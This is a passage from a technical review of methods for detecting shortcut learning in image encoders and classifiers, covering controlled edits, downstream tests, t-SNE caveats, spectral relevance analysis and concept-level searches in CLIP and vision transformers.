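An intervention changes the nuisance in an image without changing the intended feature. For example, adding a printed label to an X-ray changes the text but not the hospital where the image was taken, so it can separate the effects of the two. A BiLRP heatmap can suggest which mark to edit, but testing how the representation responds requires making the edit.

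Users can test a representation by adding, removing or swapping a spurious feature such as text. Adding the feature shows whether it is enough to move an image towards others that carry it, and removing it shows whether the encoder depends on it. In a collection of 200 X-rays, half of them with text, a swap adds text to the 100 without it and removes it from the other 100, so the amount of text stays the same. All 200 images change group if the groups follow only the text, and none do if the groups follow only the diagnosis. Most real encoders will fall between these extremes, and the share of images that change group is a useful measure.

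An unchanged result after removing a nuisance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a second nuisance, such as image sharpness, may carry the same information about the hospital. Incomplete removal can also leave the result unchanged, as happened when the horse Hans could still see past his small blinders.

### When the edit causes the change

Painting over a label can leave a flat patch with hard edges, or cover part of a lung. Saving the file then compresses it again. Ramos and colleagues note that existing datasets contain already processed photographs, so their own compression was added to an earlier one. A pasted mark may also look different from the originals, and the encoder may respond to that difference.

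The order of masking and cropping also matters. Ramos and colleagues describe the 95% mask in their revised paper, which they applied after cropping, as equivalent to the 90% mask in the conference version. Cropping after masking probably trims some of the visible border, so tests with the same nominal mask can leave different amounts of the picture visible.

Several controls help to separate the effect of the nuisance feature from the effect of the edit itself. One is to cover a similar patch elsewhere, as in the LAION study of printed words. Another is to resave the unedited images in exactly the same way as the edited ones. The virtual layers that split an anomaly score by frequency can show whether the edit has added fine traces, such as hard edges, that the model responds to.

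A model that ignores the nuisance is also a good control. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the output of a second classifier, a deep network that did not rely on the tag, hardly changed, so the cut had evidently not spoiled the pictures.

The direction of the errors is further evidence. In the skin-lesion test by Dreyer and colleagues, a red tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 21 points but raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. If the tint had merely damaged the images, accuracy would more likely have fallen for both.

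### Checking the task

A representation can respond strongly to a nuisance that the downstream classifier ignores, so the last step is to test performance on the downstream task. The test set must break the correlation between class and nuisance, and the results should include separate figures for each combination of the two, because an average over the original mixture would hide the failure.

Carretero and colleagues raised the correlation between hospital and disease in training while keeping it at zero in testing. They also measured how strongly their six encoders grouped slides by hospital. Kaiko grouped them most strongly, followed by H-Optimus-1, and these two had the lowest average accuracy downstream. CONCH and KEEP grouped them least and had the highest accuracy. Grouping by hospital was therefore a good predictor of downstream accuracy for these six encoders, though part of the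 ranking may reflect general ability.

The choice of downstream classifier still mattered. CONCH averaged 85.0% with one aggregator and 81.4% with the other, while KEEP averaged 76.5% with the first and 78.8% with the second. A pass or failure therefore applies only to the encoder and classifier tested together, and the test needs to be repeated if the classifier changes.

Small groups make the result unreliable. If a fifth of the 200 X-rays were held out for testing, that set would include only about four ill patients without text, so a single error would change the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting shortcuts when such cases are rare. They found that having so few cases makes a validation set unreliable for choosing settings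 or the best model. A correction may then seem to work only because it suited a handful of images.

### Maps that suggest where to look

All of these steps depend on the list of candidate features, because nobody can balance or edit a feature they have not thought of. Many searches for unlisted features start with a t-SNE map. In earlier work, de Jong saw tissue patches cluster by hospital on such a map, which led to the robustness index.

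A two-dimensional map alone cannot show whether a representation follows the intended structure. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts most distances, except those between close neighbours, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them can be misleading. A different setting or random start can also change the map. A nuisance feature that a probe could easily detect may not appear on the map if it contributes little to distances.

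Colouring the points can also mislead, because the colours show only the labels someone chose to plot. A map of the 200 X-rays could have two clusters, one with 80% ill patients and the other with 80% healthy patients. If the points were coloured by diagnosis, the map would look like a representation of disease with some errors. Only colouring them by text would show that the clusters match the text exactly.

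Counting neighbours in the full representation measures grouping that a map shows only visually. In maps by Ramos and colleagues, photographs grouped by camera type for CLIP but mixed more evenly for a network trained with labels. Among each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, 70.0% shared its camera type in CLIP, compared with 53.1% in the network trained with labels.

### Clustering the explanations

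Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups images by the reason for a model's output. It starts by using relevance propagation to make a heatmap for every image in a class. After shrinking the heatmaps to the same small size, it links similar ones in a network, for example with a strength of

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. With S as the table of all these strengths and D as a diagonal matrix of their row totals, the method computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. The number of eigenvalues close to zero, before a clear jump, suggests how many separate groups there are.

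In a small example, four heatmaps form two pairs. The link within each pair has strength 1, and each heatmap has a single link of strength 0.1 to the other pair. The eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian are 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2, and the large gap between the second and third suggests two groups. A person then looks at typical images from each group and decides whether the features the model uses are acceptable. A t-SNE map can help people view the groups, but the analysis doesn't depend on it.

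The method found four groups of horse pictures. The classifier had relied on the horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two. The tag accounted for two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape pictures.

The method also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The deep network that ignored the source tag accepted only square images, so padding filled the borders. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

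Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to classifiers and game-playing networks, which have an output to explain. An encoder has no class output, so a user would have to explain a probe's prediction or a similarity score. The method can find only cues that leave a recognisable pattern in the heatmaps, and if a label's position varies between images, their heatmaps may be split across many small groups.

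Clustering relevance heatmaps works well in easy cases. Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left every other digit white, and the zeros' heatmaps formed two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. But they report that the method works less well when the features are complex or one group is very small. They recommend using relevance maps from deeper layers when cues overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

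### Searching the components of a representation

Newer methods examine the network's internal components. Dreyer and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to flag components that matter unusually much for a picture. Their search can also flag components that matter but match no expected description. Someone still has to recognise what a flagged component responds to, and for most components in the CLIP model the team examined, the images that activated them most strongly had little visible in common.

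Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for connections between components. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates part of the computation in each layer of a vision transformer using a small number of active concepts. Each concept reads from one layer and writes to later ones. The strength of the link from concept s to concept t is

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t both active) × ⟨what s writes, what t reads⟩

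The first factor weakens links between concepts that rarely occur together. When Chen, Li and Peng disabled the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they disabled random concepts instead, accuracy was 66%. Strong links therefore identify concepts that CLIP's accuracy depends on.

To find shortcuts, researchers looked for concepts that were strongly linked to a class but rarely appeared in pictures of it. They drew these pictures from three datasets to avoid the biases of any single one. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the search linked freight cars to graffiti and hummingbirds to bird feeders, which matches earlier findings.

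They also tried removing a shortcut from a CLIP-based classifier that used backgrounds to identify birds. Disabling the concepts specific to land or water raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71%, and lowered accuracy on landbirds there from 98% to 95%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen active concepts lowered accuracy on those waterbirds to 22%, so deletion can itself do a lot of damage. The comparison covers only birds on land. Making the classifier favour "waterbird" would also raise accuracy on waterbirds, but the small loss on landbirds suggests that this was not the main effect.

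Neither search has a measured hit rate (the share of flagged concepts that are real shortcuts). Dreyer and colleagues report more than 220 failure cases after inspecting the flagged components by hand, but that count doesn't show how many flags were wrong or how many shortcuts the search missed. Chen, Li and Peng illustrate their discovery method with two classes. They call it automatic, but acknowledge that a person has to interpret the concepts and that the links do not fully capture causes.

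*ShortcutProbe* (2025) detects shortcuts in a trained classifier without labels for the nuisance. It notes that other methods that train without these labels still use them in validation to specify which biases to correct.

Rarity is also an unreliable sign that a feature is a nuisance. Graffiti can be recognised as one because many pictures of freight cars lack it. But if every picture of a disease came from one hospital, the hospital's stain would appear as often as the disease, and the method of Chen, Li and Peng would class the stain as a genuine cause. Finding that shortcut requires images of the same disease from a second hospital.
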